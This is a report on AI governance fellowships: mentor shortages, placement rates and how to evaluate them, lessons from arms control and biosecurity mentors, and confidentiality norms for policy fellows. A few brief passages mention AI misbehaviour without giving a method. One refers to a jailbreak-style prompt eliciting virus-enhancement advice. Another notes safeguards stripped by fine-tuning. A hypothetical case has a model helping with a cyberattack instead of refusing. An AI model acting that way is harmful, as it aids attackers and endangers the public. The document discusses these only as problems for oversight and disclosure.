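The number of places has grown quickly since then. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 81 people took part in its three-month fellowships in 2025, up 125%, which implies 36 in 2024. (The director's introduction to the report gives 74 for 2025.) GovAI planned for about 100 in 2026. IAPS started with 12 fellows in 2024, has 28 in its 2026 cohort, and expects to take up to 45 next spring. Together, the two organisations went from 48 places in 2024 to about 128 in 2026.

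Mentors are harder to count. MATS had four governance mentors in summer 2024 and offered eight policy and governance streams in autumn 2026. These figures are only roughly comparable, because a stream can have more than one mentor and one of the eight is mostly engineering research on AI agents. Some people also mentor for more than one programme, so a total across programmes would count them twice.

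GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025. If the team had supervised every fellow itself, each researcher would have had nearly five that year, compared with about three for the original 11 in 2024. GovAI hoped to expand the team by a further 25–50% in 2026, which would keep the figure between four and five. It can run a fellowship of this size because it also recruits supervisors from its wider network, but it doesn't say how large that network is.

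By winter 2026 MATS was accepting 27% of mentor applicants, down from 100% in summer 2022. It now has more volunteers than it wants, but it could still be short of good governance mentors, because the 27% figure covers every track and most MATS mentors work on technical safety.

Some programmes also lack people to organise the teaching. The Horizon Institute for Public Service says in a job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), that staff capacity is the biggest obstacle to its further expansion. Clarke reported that the think tank Rethink Priorities had struggled to grow until it hired a research manager.

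The shortage has eased for established programmes in London and Washington, which now find supervisors for far more fellows than they did in 2024. It probably hasn't ended, because employers interviewed for MATS in late 2025 still described organisations without enough senior people to train juniors, and competition for places has become much fiercer.

In 2023 GovAI accepted roughly 5% of applicants to its summer fellowship and was already rejecting people it considered very promising. It received 9,700 applications in 2024, or about 270 per place. In 2025 it received 18,000, but the number of places grew faster, so applications per place fell to about 220. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* reports 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants, or about 190 per place. At the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), applications for the research fellowship rose to 9.5 times their 2024 level while the core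 team grew from 20 to 28, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

These figures exaggerate the shortage of mentors. Someone who applies to five fellowships adds five applications but needs only one mentor, and AI has made applications quicker to write. Acceptance rates also depend on which applicants a programme counts. MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who began an application for summer 2025, but about 7% of those who completed every stage. A more useful figure would be the number of rejected applicants whom a mentor would gladly have supervised, but programmes don't publish it.

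### How many hours mentoring takes

A mentor who meets a fellow for one to two hours a week will spend 12 to 24 hours in meetings over twelve weeks, not counting time spent reading drafts. At that rate, 100 fellows need 1,200 to 2,400 hours of meetings. A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so one person's working year, or a little more, would cover all the meetings for a programme the size of GovAI's.

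That is surprisingly little, which suggests the total number of hours isn't the main constraint. Mentors have to know the fellow's subject, be free during the same twelve weeks and be willing. For example, somebody who understands chip export controls can't easily supervise a project on Brussels standards bodies.

Reading three drafts at two hours each would add six hours of work per fellow. A mentor with three fellows would spend three to six hours a week in meetings, plus 18 hours in total on drafts that would probably arrive close together near the deadline. One MATS mentor usually meets the whole group two or three times a week, which uses less of the mentor's time per fellow but gives each fellow less individual attention.

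Programmes can use less experienced mentors for some purposes. Horizon's Career Accelerator, which gives each participant a mentor, served more than 60 people in its first two cohorts, and Horizon wants to reach 100 to 150 or more a year. The Horizon Fellowship has only a little over 100 current fellows and alumni, who could barely meet that demand even if they all volunteered, so Horizon needs other practitioners too. But mentors who explain how congressional offices hire don't need to be able to judge a research agenda, so many more people can fill the role.

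### Outside the United States and Europe

Policy experience is largely specific to the country where it was gained. A reader of Clarke's post pointed out that the same person could be highly qualified to develop policy in Britain and badly underqualified to do it for India or Finland. Mentors have the same limitation, so another supervisor in London is little help to a newcomer in Lagos who needs to know how Nigerian legislators work.

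Such mentors have plenty to teach. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, count 13 African countries that had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. They also describe four AI bills that passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives in December 2024 and have since been combined. One of these requires risk assessments but, unlike the EU's AI Act, doesn't sort AI systems by risk level. A mentor in Europe could explain the EU's categories, but someone who has worked with Nigerian regulators would be better placed to say whether those regulators could enforce them.

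There seems to be no count of mentors by country, but Okolo and Raji show why mentors are likely to be scarce. Many of the leading universities that teach AI are in the United States and Britain, and skilled researchers often move abroad for better pay and resources. The fellowships only partly make up for this. GovAI's London fellowship takes applicants from anywhere, and IAPS accepts remote fellows in many countries but can't sponsor American or British work visas. Horizon is open to US citizens and green card holders, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*. Remote fellows can learn research methods from a distant supervisor, but they still have to find someone at home to teach them their country's politics.

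### Where alumni go

Nearly every Horizon fellow finds a host. Horizon claimed a 100% placement rate in January and "nearly 100%" in the summer notice from Binghamton University. This mainly shows that Horizon selects people whom offices want and introduces them well. Hosts also don't have to pay the fellows' salaries. The jobs fellows take afterwards are a better test, because employers then have to pay them.

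TechCongress has placed more fellows over a longer period. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* puts the total at 130 by the end of 2025, and Khan gives nearly 140 by June 2026. TechCongress' advice to host offices gives 95, which is apparently an older figure. Only some fellows work on AI. In TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, nine of the 15 fellows in the 2026 class have AI among their subjects, while others work on privacy, energy or modernising a committee.

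The programmes measure later careers in quite different ways:

| Programme | What counts | When | Share of alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Full-time role in policy or government | After the fellowship, no date given | Over 90% |
| TechCongress | Full-time job on congressional staff | Any time after the fellowship | 35 of 130 fellows, or 27% |
| TechCongress | Work in the public sector or "social impact" | Not stated | About two thirds |
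| GovAI | Longer-term role in AI governance | One year after the fellowship | About 60% |

Horizon's and GovAI's rates aren't comparable, though Horizon's looks much better. GovAI counts only AI governance and excludes temporary jobs, and some of the other 40% are in graduate school or working on AI safety. Horizon counts an alum with a full-time job in biotechnology policy as a success. TechCongress's rate likewise depends on the aim. It is 27% if the aim is to staff Congress, or two thirds if it is to bring technologists into public service more broadly. It is also unclear how many of the 35 still work in Congress.

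*Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation by the donor-advising charity Founders Pledge, reports that all of Horizon's alumni had stayed in policy or public service when it had placed just over 50 fellows. The rate may have fallen since then, or Horizon may have tightened the definition. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but it judged that it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers.

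### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people, and 90 of them work in policy two years later. If 60 would have found policy work without the fellowship, it added 30 people to the field. If 85 would have, it added only five, although the programme can still advertise a 90% success rate.

At $130,000 each, the base salary for a mid-level Horizon fellow, 100 one-year fellowships cost $13 million. That is about $430,000 for each extra person in policy if the gain is 30 people, and $2.6 million if it is five. These two results would justify very different budgets, although the money also pays for a year of each fellow's work.

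Careful selection makes the problem worse, because it favours people who would probably have succeeded anyway. Ten of the 28 fellows in IAPS's 2026 cohort are senior fellows, including a former senior army official and someone who led AI regulation work in the British government. These fellows may gain a lot from learning about AI, but it would be odd to credit a three-month fellowship for their careers in policy.

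A better test compares applicants just above and just below the cut-off. If a programme admits everyone who scores 80 or more, applicants who scored 81 and 79 are probably very similar, and the difference in their scores may be due to which reviewer read the form. If many more of those who scored 81 work in policy two years later, the fellowship is the most likely reason.

The groups near the cut-off would be small, however. With n people on each side, and shares p₁ and p₂ in policy jobs, the standard error of the gap is:

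standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

If nine of the ten applicants just above the admission cutoff work in policy, and six of the ten just below it do, the gap is 30 percentage points and the standard error is about 18. The gap is less than two standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it. Five similar cohorts would put 50 people on each side and reduce the standard error to about eight points, which would make the same gap convincing. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, and it would understate the benefit if many of those just below the cutoff went on to a similar fellowship elsewhere.

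### A comparison with rejected finalists

*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) compares fellows with finalists who didn't become fellows in four American fellowships that place people in government, including the Presidential Management Fellows Program. It tracks the careers of 2,141 people across both groups through public professional profiles.

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the finalists' change over time from the fellows' change. Suppose the share of fellows with government jobs rose from 20% to 70%, while the finalists' share rose from 20% to 40%. The estimated effect would be 50 − 20 = 30 points. Those shares are invented, but Linos and colleagues also found a 30-point effect for the year after the fellowship. The effect then shrank but remained statistically significant for at least eight years after the fellowship began.

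A simple success rate can be misleading, since 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point afterwards. They were about as likely as the fellows to have a job, but more of them worked in universities, professional services and private companies.

This is the best evidence that a placement can change a career, though it may overstate the effect. In some programmes, the comparison group was finalists who didn't end up in a placement. If agencies passed over the weaker candidates, those candidates might have struggled to get government jobs later too. The method removes constant differences between the groups, but not one that matters only once people apply for jobs.

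The result applies best to Horizon and TechCongress, which also place people in government offices. It is much weaker evidence about GovAI, IAPS and MATS, whose fellows mostly do research outside government. None of the four fellowships studied specialises in AI, and salaries at AI companies might draw more alumni away.

The result also doesn't show that mentoring was the cause. Federal hiring takes 98 days on average, more than twice as long as in the private sector, and some agencies can hire a fellow directly when the fellowship ends. Fellows at those agencies would have had that advantage even if their supervisors had taught them nothing. Linos and colleagues say they can't identify which part of a fellowship produces the effect.

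AI programmes could learn more from records they already have. GovAI recently built its first full database of its alumni's careers, and adding those of the finalists it rejected would cost little compared with running another cohort. To find out what mentors contribute, GovAI could randomly give half of its 100 yearly fellows an extra hour with their supervisor each week, which would take 600 hours of supervisors' time. Outside experts could then grade the fellows' final papers without knowing who had received the extra hour.

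## Comparison with older fields: mentors from arms control, biosecurity and technology policy

AI governance is short of mentors, but other fields have been trying to control dangerous technologies for decades. Their veterans have negotiated treaties, run inspections, written export rules and handled research that others could misuse. Few people in AI governance have done any of this, partly because there have been so few AI agreements. Programmes could recruit these veterans as mentors, or copy how their fields train newcomers.

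### How the older fields train newcomers

The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship has placed newcomers to arms control in Washington think tanks and advocacy groups since 1987. Fellows stay for six to nine months and choose their host. According to the Scoville Peace Fellowship's *What Fellows Do*, a senior member of the host's staff supervises the fellow, and the two sign a contract listing the projects and their expected outputs. Each fellow also picks two mentors, a former fellow and a member of the fellowship's board. One alumna recalls monthly check-ins with them.

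AAAS tells its fellows to find extra mentors themselves, whereas Scoville gives each fellow two, a former fellow and a board member. Providing mentors should help shy fellows most. The former fellow can explain what a host is really like, and the board member usually knows the wider field.

Daryl Kimball, an early fellow, now runs the Arms Control Association, whose policy director is also a former fellow. Kimball credits his supervisor and mentor, David Lewis, with teaching him about writing, media outreach and organisation, in an account published by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. Kimball joined the host organisation's staff within a year and later led its campaign for a law to halt US nuclear tests.

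The evidence on results is thin. The Scoville Peace Fellowship's *Impact* reports 222 fellowships and 129 fellows who earned a master's, law degree or doctorate. But *EAs interested in US policy consider the Scoville Fellowship*, a guide for people in the effective altruism movement, put the acceptance rate at under 3%, and many people selected that carefully would have gone to graduate school anyway. One alumnus, Philipp Bleek, says that without the fellowship he would probably be working on something like environmental policy or trade. His statement does address what would have happened otherwise, but the fellowship chose it for its website.

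The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship at Johns Hopkins University offers much less individual guidance. Participants keep their jobs or stay in graduate school. Over ten months they attend two workshops and a symposium with alumni, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship*. The centre promises networking with senior people in the field but doesn't mention an assigned mentor. It chose 25 fellows for 2026 from more than 270 applicants, according to its *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025). This format suits people who already have a boss or an academic adviser to read their drafts much better than it would suit a newcomer without one.

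In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the programme $2.74 million over three years, because its first funder, the Department of Defense, was not planning to renew its support. The grant covers about 28 fellows a year at roughly $33,000 each, including the cost of alumni events. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* gives reasons for the grant that are familiar from AI governance, namely that biosecurity had too few experts and no proper pipeline of future leaders. The foundation based its high opinion of the programme on the programme's reputation, the centre that runs it and the view of a programme officer who had been a fellow in 2012, and cited no formal evaluation.

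In technology policy, Horizon's Career Accelerator matches each participant with a practitioner. One participant, quoted by the La Follette School, had expected the move into Washington policy to take years but credits Horizon with helping launch a policy career within months. The school gives no figures on how typical this is.

Evaluators in neighbouring fields have mostly asked alumni for their opinions. *Field Epidemiology and Public Health Microbiology training* reports a 2021 survey of people who had completed two-year European fellowships in tracking disease outbreaks. Of 192 respondents, 90% said the skills they gained had improved their performance at work. But the survey went to members of an alumni network, and only 281 of the 732 members took part, so it probably over-represents people who liked the programme. The National Academies also surveyed former fellows when they assessed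 a senior fellowship in peace research, and *Views of Former Fellows* reports replies from 116 of the 184 contacted. Surveys like these can't isolate what a mentor added, so Scoville's two-mentor design is a sensible one for an AI programme to copy, but it is unproven.

### Recruiting veterans as learners or as mentors

AI programmes already recruit experienced people from security policy, but mostly to teach them about AI. In April 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, chose 26 mid-career nuclear specialists from over 100 applicants for its AI-nuclear policy accelerator. *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) describes members who develop technology to monitor future arms control agreements, brief generals on nuclear weapons and manage secure communication lines between the US and other governments. The programme gives them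 policy exercises and technical training in the San Francisco Bay Area. It covers the use of AI in nuclear policy, which is only a small part of AI governance.

Horizon's 2027 fellowship has a new senior level, with a base salary of $190,000 or more, for people who typically have at least 12 years' experience. Senior fellows get the same training as other fellows, then typically take posts with more responsibility, such as leading a team's work or advising senior decision-makers. They will probably guide junior colleagues, but Binghamton University's notice about the fellowship doesn't include this in the role. Horizon doesn't require policy experience, so a senior fellow could be a veteran engineer who has never worked in government.

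Some of the senior fellows at IAPS have experience that AI governance lacks. Yvette Bourcicot represented the United States in weapons policy negotiations at the United Nations. Gabriela Ilian Ramos Patino led UNESCO's work on an AI ethics agreement that 194 countries adopted. IAPS lists both as fellows rather than mentors, so they are officially there to learn, though they may teach the younger fellows a great deal informally.

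The evidence that programmes recruit such people as mentors is much weaker. Horizon's Career Accelerator recruits policy practitioners as mentors, but Horizon doesn't say how many come from arms control or biosecurity. The Federation of American Scientists is another possible source of such mentors, since it hosts Scoville fellows and its staff mentor its AI policy fellows, but those staff may never have worked on arms control.

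Informal contacts are also easy to find. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports that Mallory Stewart, assistant secretary of state for arms control under President Biden, later joined the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank. Michelle Parker, an IAPS senior fellow, is also a fellow in AI and national security at the council. Stewart would be an excellent mentor for someone working on AI agreements, but there seems to be no public account of her doing this.

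AI governance researchers also join programmes in older fields. The 2026 biosecurity class at Johns Hopkins includes Luca Righetti of GovAI, and the previous class included someone from the UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. An AI researcher who joins such a programme meets the field's veterans without anyone having to recruit them as mentors. This may be the easiest way to find a mentor for people whose work already touches on biology or weapons.

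### Skills that transfer

Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, is the most obvious thing an arms control veteran could teach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement that borrows heavily from arms control. It takes language from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring. Its challenge inspections, which let one party demand a check on a suspicious site, follow the Chemical Weapons Convention.

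Many of the technical tools for checking AI agreements don't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections of data centres can often take their place. Getting access for inspectors is a political problem with a long history in arms control. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recalls this history and suggests a modest form of inspection, in which inspectors would check randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest data centres for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. This would protect most trade secrets.

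If someone has tampered with a share p of the racks, and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is roughly:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of the racks in a very large data centre are compromised, checking 150 gives a 95% chance of finding one. If only 0.2% are, the same inspection has a 26% chance. The negotiators therefore have to decide how small a violation matters and find out how many racks the other side will let them open. A newcomer with a technical background can do this calculation in a minute but may not think to ask those questions before designing the equipment, whereas a former inspector probably would.

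Experience with interagency work should transfer too, though nobody seems to have tested this. An American arms control official has to get the departments of State, Defense and Energy to agree on a position before presenting it to another government. The same departments help the Commerce Department review export licences, including those for advanced chips. A mentor who knows how they settle disputes can therefore help AI policy researchers almost immediately.

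Veterans also know about sharing information with people they don't fully trust. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology for AI. One of them, a study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China, found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. American and Chinese AI companies would have the same problem if they compared safety methods. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, doubts that AI developers could leave safety research until the end and rely on secrecy to keep their lead, because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its strict security.

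### Differences that don't go away

Governments controlled nuclear technology almost from the start, but private companies lead AI development. Arms control scholars Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier AI companies can alter global security faster than governments and international organisations can design rules. A mentor who spent a career talking to foreign ministries may know little about how a company decides to release a model, or who inside it could stop the release.

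AI also changes much faster. Negotiators can spend years on a missile treaty because the missiles will probably still be in service when they finish, but an AI agreement that took as long could cover models that nobody uses any more. A rival's progress is also hard to judge. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap but capable models surprised many people.

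Finally, many arms control agreements depend on counting objects such as missile launchers. A trained AI model is a file that can be copied without removing the original, so the formula for checking racks is no help in finding a stolen copy. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), little can be done about the spread of a model once a developer releases it openly, and people can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. Many proposals concentrate on chips because they are easier to count. But chips aren't radioactive, which makes them harder to detect than uranium, and controlling them does nothing about models that have already leaked.

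Biosecurity is probably closer to AI in these respects than nuclear arms control is. Universities and companies do much of the research, and someone can email a dangerous genetic sequence as easily as an AI model. A biosecurity mentor is therefore less likely to assume that a government owns the technology or that inspectors can count it. Much more has been written about the nuclear comparison, so this account of biosecurity is mostly a guess.

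### Whether a borrowed mentor misleads

The best argument against mentors from older fields is that they will make mistakes that newcomers can't detect. An arms control veteran knows that controlling uranium and plutonium slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and may conclude that controlling compute will do the same for AI. A fellow who trusts the veteran could spend three months defending a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, even though Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer. The mentor's long experience makes this worse because it gives the fellow good reason to defer.

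The comparison with nuclear arms control can also fail at a more basic level. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI's strategic value is continuous, whereas acquiring a first nuclear weapon is a single decisive step. If so, there may be no obvious threshold for an agreement to enforce. Many people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Hatz finds that most analyses of this idea stress its limits, including the agency's own trouble with enforcement.

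*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that traditional arms control isn't ready for military AI, but still uses nuclear weapons as its main framework, partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. Those intuitions make the argument easier to follow, but they can be wrong.

Defenders reply that a good mentor passes on the craft of policy, which doesn't depend on the subject. Kimball learned to write, deal with the media and organise, skills that would be just as useful in AI policy. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, calls the comparison between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". A veteran can teach a newcomer to ask what inspectors must observe, who has to reveal it, what else they will learn in the process and whether they would detect a violation in time. These questions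 are still worth asking about AI, though the answers will be different.

Old failures can be useful too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to one of the works Hatz reviews. Someone who knows this history will ask which countries any AI agreement would leave permanently behind. That question is helpful because it doesn't assume that AI resembles nuclear weapons.

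Mentors from arms control, biosecurity and technology policy can probably teach AI governance researchers about negotiation, writing and building support. They are less likely to know whether a measure would work, because that depends on the technology. Their advice is therefore much more useful for judging what can be adopted than what would work afterwards.

### One mentor for the subject and one for the craft

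The obvious solution is to give each newcomer two mentors. If a newcomer is writing a proposal for data centre inspections, an AI specialist can explain how a company might hide a training run, and a former arms control official can explain why a government would refuse to let the inspectors in. Having both mentors also makes it easier to notice what the other doesn't know.

The second mentor needn't take much time. Scoville's monthly check-ins add up to six to nine conversations over a fellowship. In a three-month AI fellowship with 100 fellows, an hour a month with a craft mentor would add 300 hours, at most a quarter of the time that weekly meetings with the main mentor already take. Those hours could come from people outside AI governance, so they wouldn't worsen the field's shortage of mentors.

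The two mentors will sometimes disagree. The AI specialist may want to retest every model each month, while the former official doubts that any agency could hire enough evaluators. Writing one memo that answers both mentors gives a fellow good practice in policy judgment. But a fellow with only ten weeks could get stuck between them, so the programme should make clear at the start which mentor supervises and has the final say.

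Craft mentors would also need to know enough about AI to notice when an old lesson doesn't apply. The 26 members of the AI-nuclear accelerator would be good people to ask first, because they have worked in arms control and nuclear policy and joined the programme to learn about AI. But many still work for the US government and may need their employer's permission to advise a fellow on live policy.

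## Written rules and first-hand accounts: discretion, confidentiality and reputation

An official who mentors a fellow has to decide how much to tell them about ongoing policy work, and the fellow has to learn similar discretion before anyone will invite them to important meetings. Official documents set out some of the expectations. The rest are customs, and most of the evidence about them comes from career guides and interviews. These sources are probably too positive, because people who lost a job over a careless remark seldom contribute to them.

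### Deliberations inside an office

Staff need to be able to tell a member of Congress that a bill is badly drafted without their advice reaching the press. The Committee on House Administration Democrats' *Model Employee Handbook*, a template from the 2023–24 Congress that House offices can adapt, requires staff to keep internal legislative and political strategy and constituents' personal information confidential, even after they leave the job. It also requires them to get approval before publishing an article, which matters to a fellow who arrives with a half-finished paper. Departing staff can't take the office's files, because House rules make those files the member's personal property.

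Under the standing rules of the U.S. Senate, an employee who discloses the confidential business of a committee or office can be fired and punished for contempt.

The code of conduct in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* defines employees as people on the House payroll, so House rules may not fully bind a fellow whose salary comes from outside the House. An office should therefore ask such a fellow to sign its confidentiality policy on the first day.

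Policy meetings outside government often use the Chatham House Rule, which dates from 1927. Participants "are free to use the information received", according to the London think tank Chatham House, but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else there. For example, a fellow who hears that the Commerce Department plans to lower a compute threshold may publish that, but may not add that one of the department's lawyers said so.

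A host who wants more protection has to ask for it. Under Chatham House's *Code of conduct*, "off the record" means that nobody may publish the information. The Estonian defence think tank ICDS uses a rule in between. Under its *The Chatham House Rule*, participants may use what they hear but can't say that they heard it at that meeting. Because people can easily confuse these terms, Chatham House wants organisers to make them clear at the outset and record them in writing. Chatham House disciplines people only for breaches at its own events. Elsewhere, the main penalty is not being invited back.

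### Classified and commercially sensitive facts

A fellow who gets access to classified information signs the U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. It covers spoken remarks as well as documents, and it lasts for life unless the government releases the fellow in writing. A fellow who breaches it can lose their clearance and job and may be prosecuted. If they aren't sure whether a fact is classified, they have to check with an authorised official before repeating it.

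People with access to the most sensitive intelligence have sometimes faced even tighter restrictions on their writing. In the 1980s the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that since 1981 agency staff with such access had been signing agreements that required lifelong review of their writing before publication. The rules may have changed since, but anyone who hopes to return to research should read the agreement carefully before accepting access.

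Agencies also review unclassified writing. The State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026) requires fellows as well as permanent staff to submit even what they write in a personal capacity if it concerns current foreign policy or the department's work. An essay on chip exports to China would almost certainly meet this test, though AFSA, the American diplomats' association, described an older version of it as "entirely a judgment call". Reviewers check for classified material and for other information the government could withhold from a public records request, such as companies' trade secrets.

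The department allows its reviewers 20 working days for a specialised paper and two for most social media posts, but reviews may take longer. When the limit was 30 days, The Foreign Service Journal (2014) reported that neither of the bureaus responsible kept to it. At the time, staff could publish private writing once the deadline had passed. Now they have to wait for a written reply, so a slow review can hold up a paper until it is no longer useful.

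Fellows on a State Department salary have even less freedom. Anything they publish on foreign policy as part of the fellowship counts as official, and official writing generally has to be consistent with US policy. A paper criticising export controls might therefore pass review as private work but not as a fellowship project.

### Information that could help someone do harm

Some information is dangerous even if nobody has asked the fellow to keep it quiet. An example is a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a virus more infectious. Biosecurity researchers have dealt with this problem longer than AI researchers have. A 2012 US government policy, since replaced, covered certain federally funded research that people could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Agencies and researchers had to agree on a risk-reduction plan, which could include what to publish, when, and how widely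 to distribute it. If the plan wasn't enough, the agency could ask for redactions, classify the work or stop funding it.

The policy came out during a dispute over two studies that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details. It changed its mind the following March after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared that year. A fellow shouldn't make a similar decision alone, since even a board of experts found it difficult and newcomers often don't know how much is already public. A policy paper can usually just report that a safeguard failed, with the method given only to the developer. Other researchers then can't check the result, but the developer has time to fix the problem.

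### The member's standing and the newcomer's own name

The House template warns staff that their actions reflect directly on the member. It asks them not to name their employer on personal social media, except on a professional profile such as LinkedIn, and to avoid inflammatory comments about people the office deals with. Many AI researchers would find this a big change. Brundage notes that much of the debate on AI policy happens on social media, where newcomers can get noticed, so a fellow in Congress gives up one of the easier ways to become known.

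Fellows also have to let the member take the credit. A fellow who tells a reporter "I wrote that amendment" reveals office business and makes the member look like a mouthpiece. Brundage advises newcomers to aim for experience and impact instead of credit, and says employers know that a public profile doesn't show everything. He suggests they keep track of everything they have "fingerprints" on. In a House office, this should be a list of projects, since the drafts belong to the member. The fellow should ask which projects they may mention in a job interview.

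Another custom is not to surprise colleagues. If a fellow's op-ed attacks a bill that the boss is about to support, the boss may first hear of it from the bill's angry sponsor. Part of this custom is written down. The House template includes an instruction to report press enquiries immediately, and one stated purpose of the State Department's review is to let the department prepare for an article's consequences. The custom also covers mistakes. A fellow who finds a wrong number in a memo should say so at once, because the office can correct it much more easily before a hearing than during one.

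People in policy also try not to make permanent enemies, since an opponent on one bill may be an ally on the next. A supporter of strong state AI laws had good reason to oppose Trahan and Obernolte's draft in June 2026, but by December might have wanted to help with Trahan's revised bill, which did not affect those laws. Helping would be easier for someone who had criticised the draft without accusing Trahan of working for the AI companies.

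Brundage used to worry that people would gossip about his failures, but concluded that people mostly don't think about him. This is reassuring after a rejected paper or an unsuccessful job application, but less so after breaking a confidence, because the people hurt by it have a reason to remember it and warn others.

### How mentors teach discretion

There seems to be no study of how mentors pass these norms on. Fellows who learn their jobs mainly by watching presumably pick up many of the norms that way too. A fellow might see the mentor politely refuse to discuss a draft with a lobbyist, or describe a rival's position fairly when the rival isn't there. But discretion is hard to learn by watching, because the fellow can't see what the mentor chose not to say. After a meeting, the mentor can take two minutes to explain which parts the fellow may repeat, and to whom.

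Mentors also teach discretion when they correct drafts. Suppose a fellow writes that "committee staff are worried" about a bill. If only four people were at the meeting where this came up, the committee's chair will soon work out who talked, so the mentor deletes the phrase. The mentor should say why, or the fellow may think the claim was wrong.

The mentor also decides who may attend a meeting. A fellow might start with a briefing that contains nothing sensitive, and join a negotiation with another office only after keeping smaller confidences. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it also makes favouritism easy. A fellow whom the mentor leaves out loses a chance to learn and may never find out why. It would be fairer to tell the fellow what they must do to join the next meeting.

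### A private briefing and a public paper

Suppose an engineer on a fellowship with a House committee is finishing a paper they began before the fellowship. The paper argues that AI companies shouldn't run their own safety tests. At a private briefing, an employee of one AI company tells the committee's staff that the company's newest model failed a test by helping with a cyberattack when it should have refused. The result, which the company hasn't made public, would be the best example in the paper.

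The fellow's options depend partly on the terms of the briefing. If the result is classified or off the record, the fellow can't publish it. Under the Chatham House Rule, the fellow could report that a model failed, but naming the company would reveal where the speaker works. Even without the name, readers may be able to work out which company it is. If only five companies have such a model, and three have published passing results on the same test, readers can narrow it down to two. If nobody stated any terms, the fellow should ask whoever arranged the briefing. The office also has to approve the paper, whatever the company allows.

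The fellow's supervisor could ask the company to publish the result or let the paper describe it. If the company refuses, the fellow can look for public evidence that supports the same argument, such as an independent evaluation of another model. The duty of confidentiality continues after the placement ends, so waiting until then doesn't solve the problem.

The draft may also say that every leading model passed its latest safety tests. The fellow now knows this is false and has to delete it without telling readers why, because discretion can justify leaving something out but not misleading people. With the office's permission, the fellow could add a note saying that the author has attended private briefings on AI testing.

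The fellow should leave the result out of the paper entirely. The employee may have come without the company's knowledge, and in that case even an anonymous mention could help the company identify them. The House code forbids members and employees from publicly exposing people who report wrongdoing through legally protected channels. The *Sample Whistleblower Confidentiality Policy* (2022), a template for House offices, covers whistleblowers from private companies as well as from government.

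If the company has already released the model, the failure may be putting people at risk, and a paper that takes months to publish is a poor way to warn them. The fellow should ask the supervisor what the committee plans to do about it. If the supervisor wants to ignore the problem, the fellow can ask the House Committee on Ethics which rules apply. Its *Highlights of the House Ethics Rules* (2026) promises that such conversations are confidential. The ethics committee can't judge whether the model is dangerous, but it can help the fellow avoid breaking a rule while raising the alarm.

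In most versions of this case, the fellow should keep the result out of the paper and press the committee to act on it.

### The costs of discretion

Researchers normally show their evidence so that others can check it, but discretion can prevent this and make the public evidence misleading. Suppose ten companies run the same safety test. Seven pass and publish their results, while three fail and admit it only in private briefings. Anyone relying on published results would see seven passes out of seven, and people who attended the briefings would know about the failures but couldn't disclose them.

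The usual reply is that without confidentiality, the three companies would have told nobody, so the committee would know less and the public would know no more. This is a good argument if the committee uses what it learns, but a much weaker one if years pass and a company still advertises the model as safe. One compromise is to agree at the briefing on a date after which people may publish the result.

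Discretion also hides the mentor's influence. A mentor might suggest a clause, edit the fellow's memo and introduce the fellow to the right committee staff without leaving a public trace. Senate ethics rules require a report on who pays a fellow but not on who advises one, which is part of why undisclosed networks cause disputes. Discretion makes mentors harder to assess too, because a newcomer can't look up which of their past suggestions worked. Mentors can help by letting fellows thank them by name in published papers and by showing fellows some of their own old predictions.

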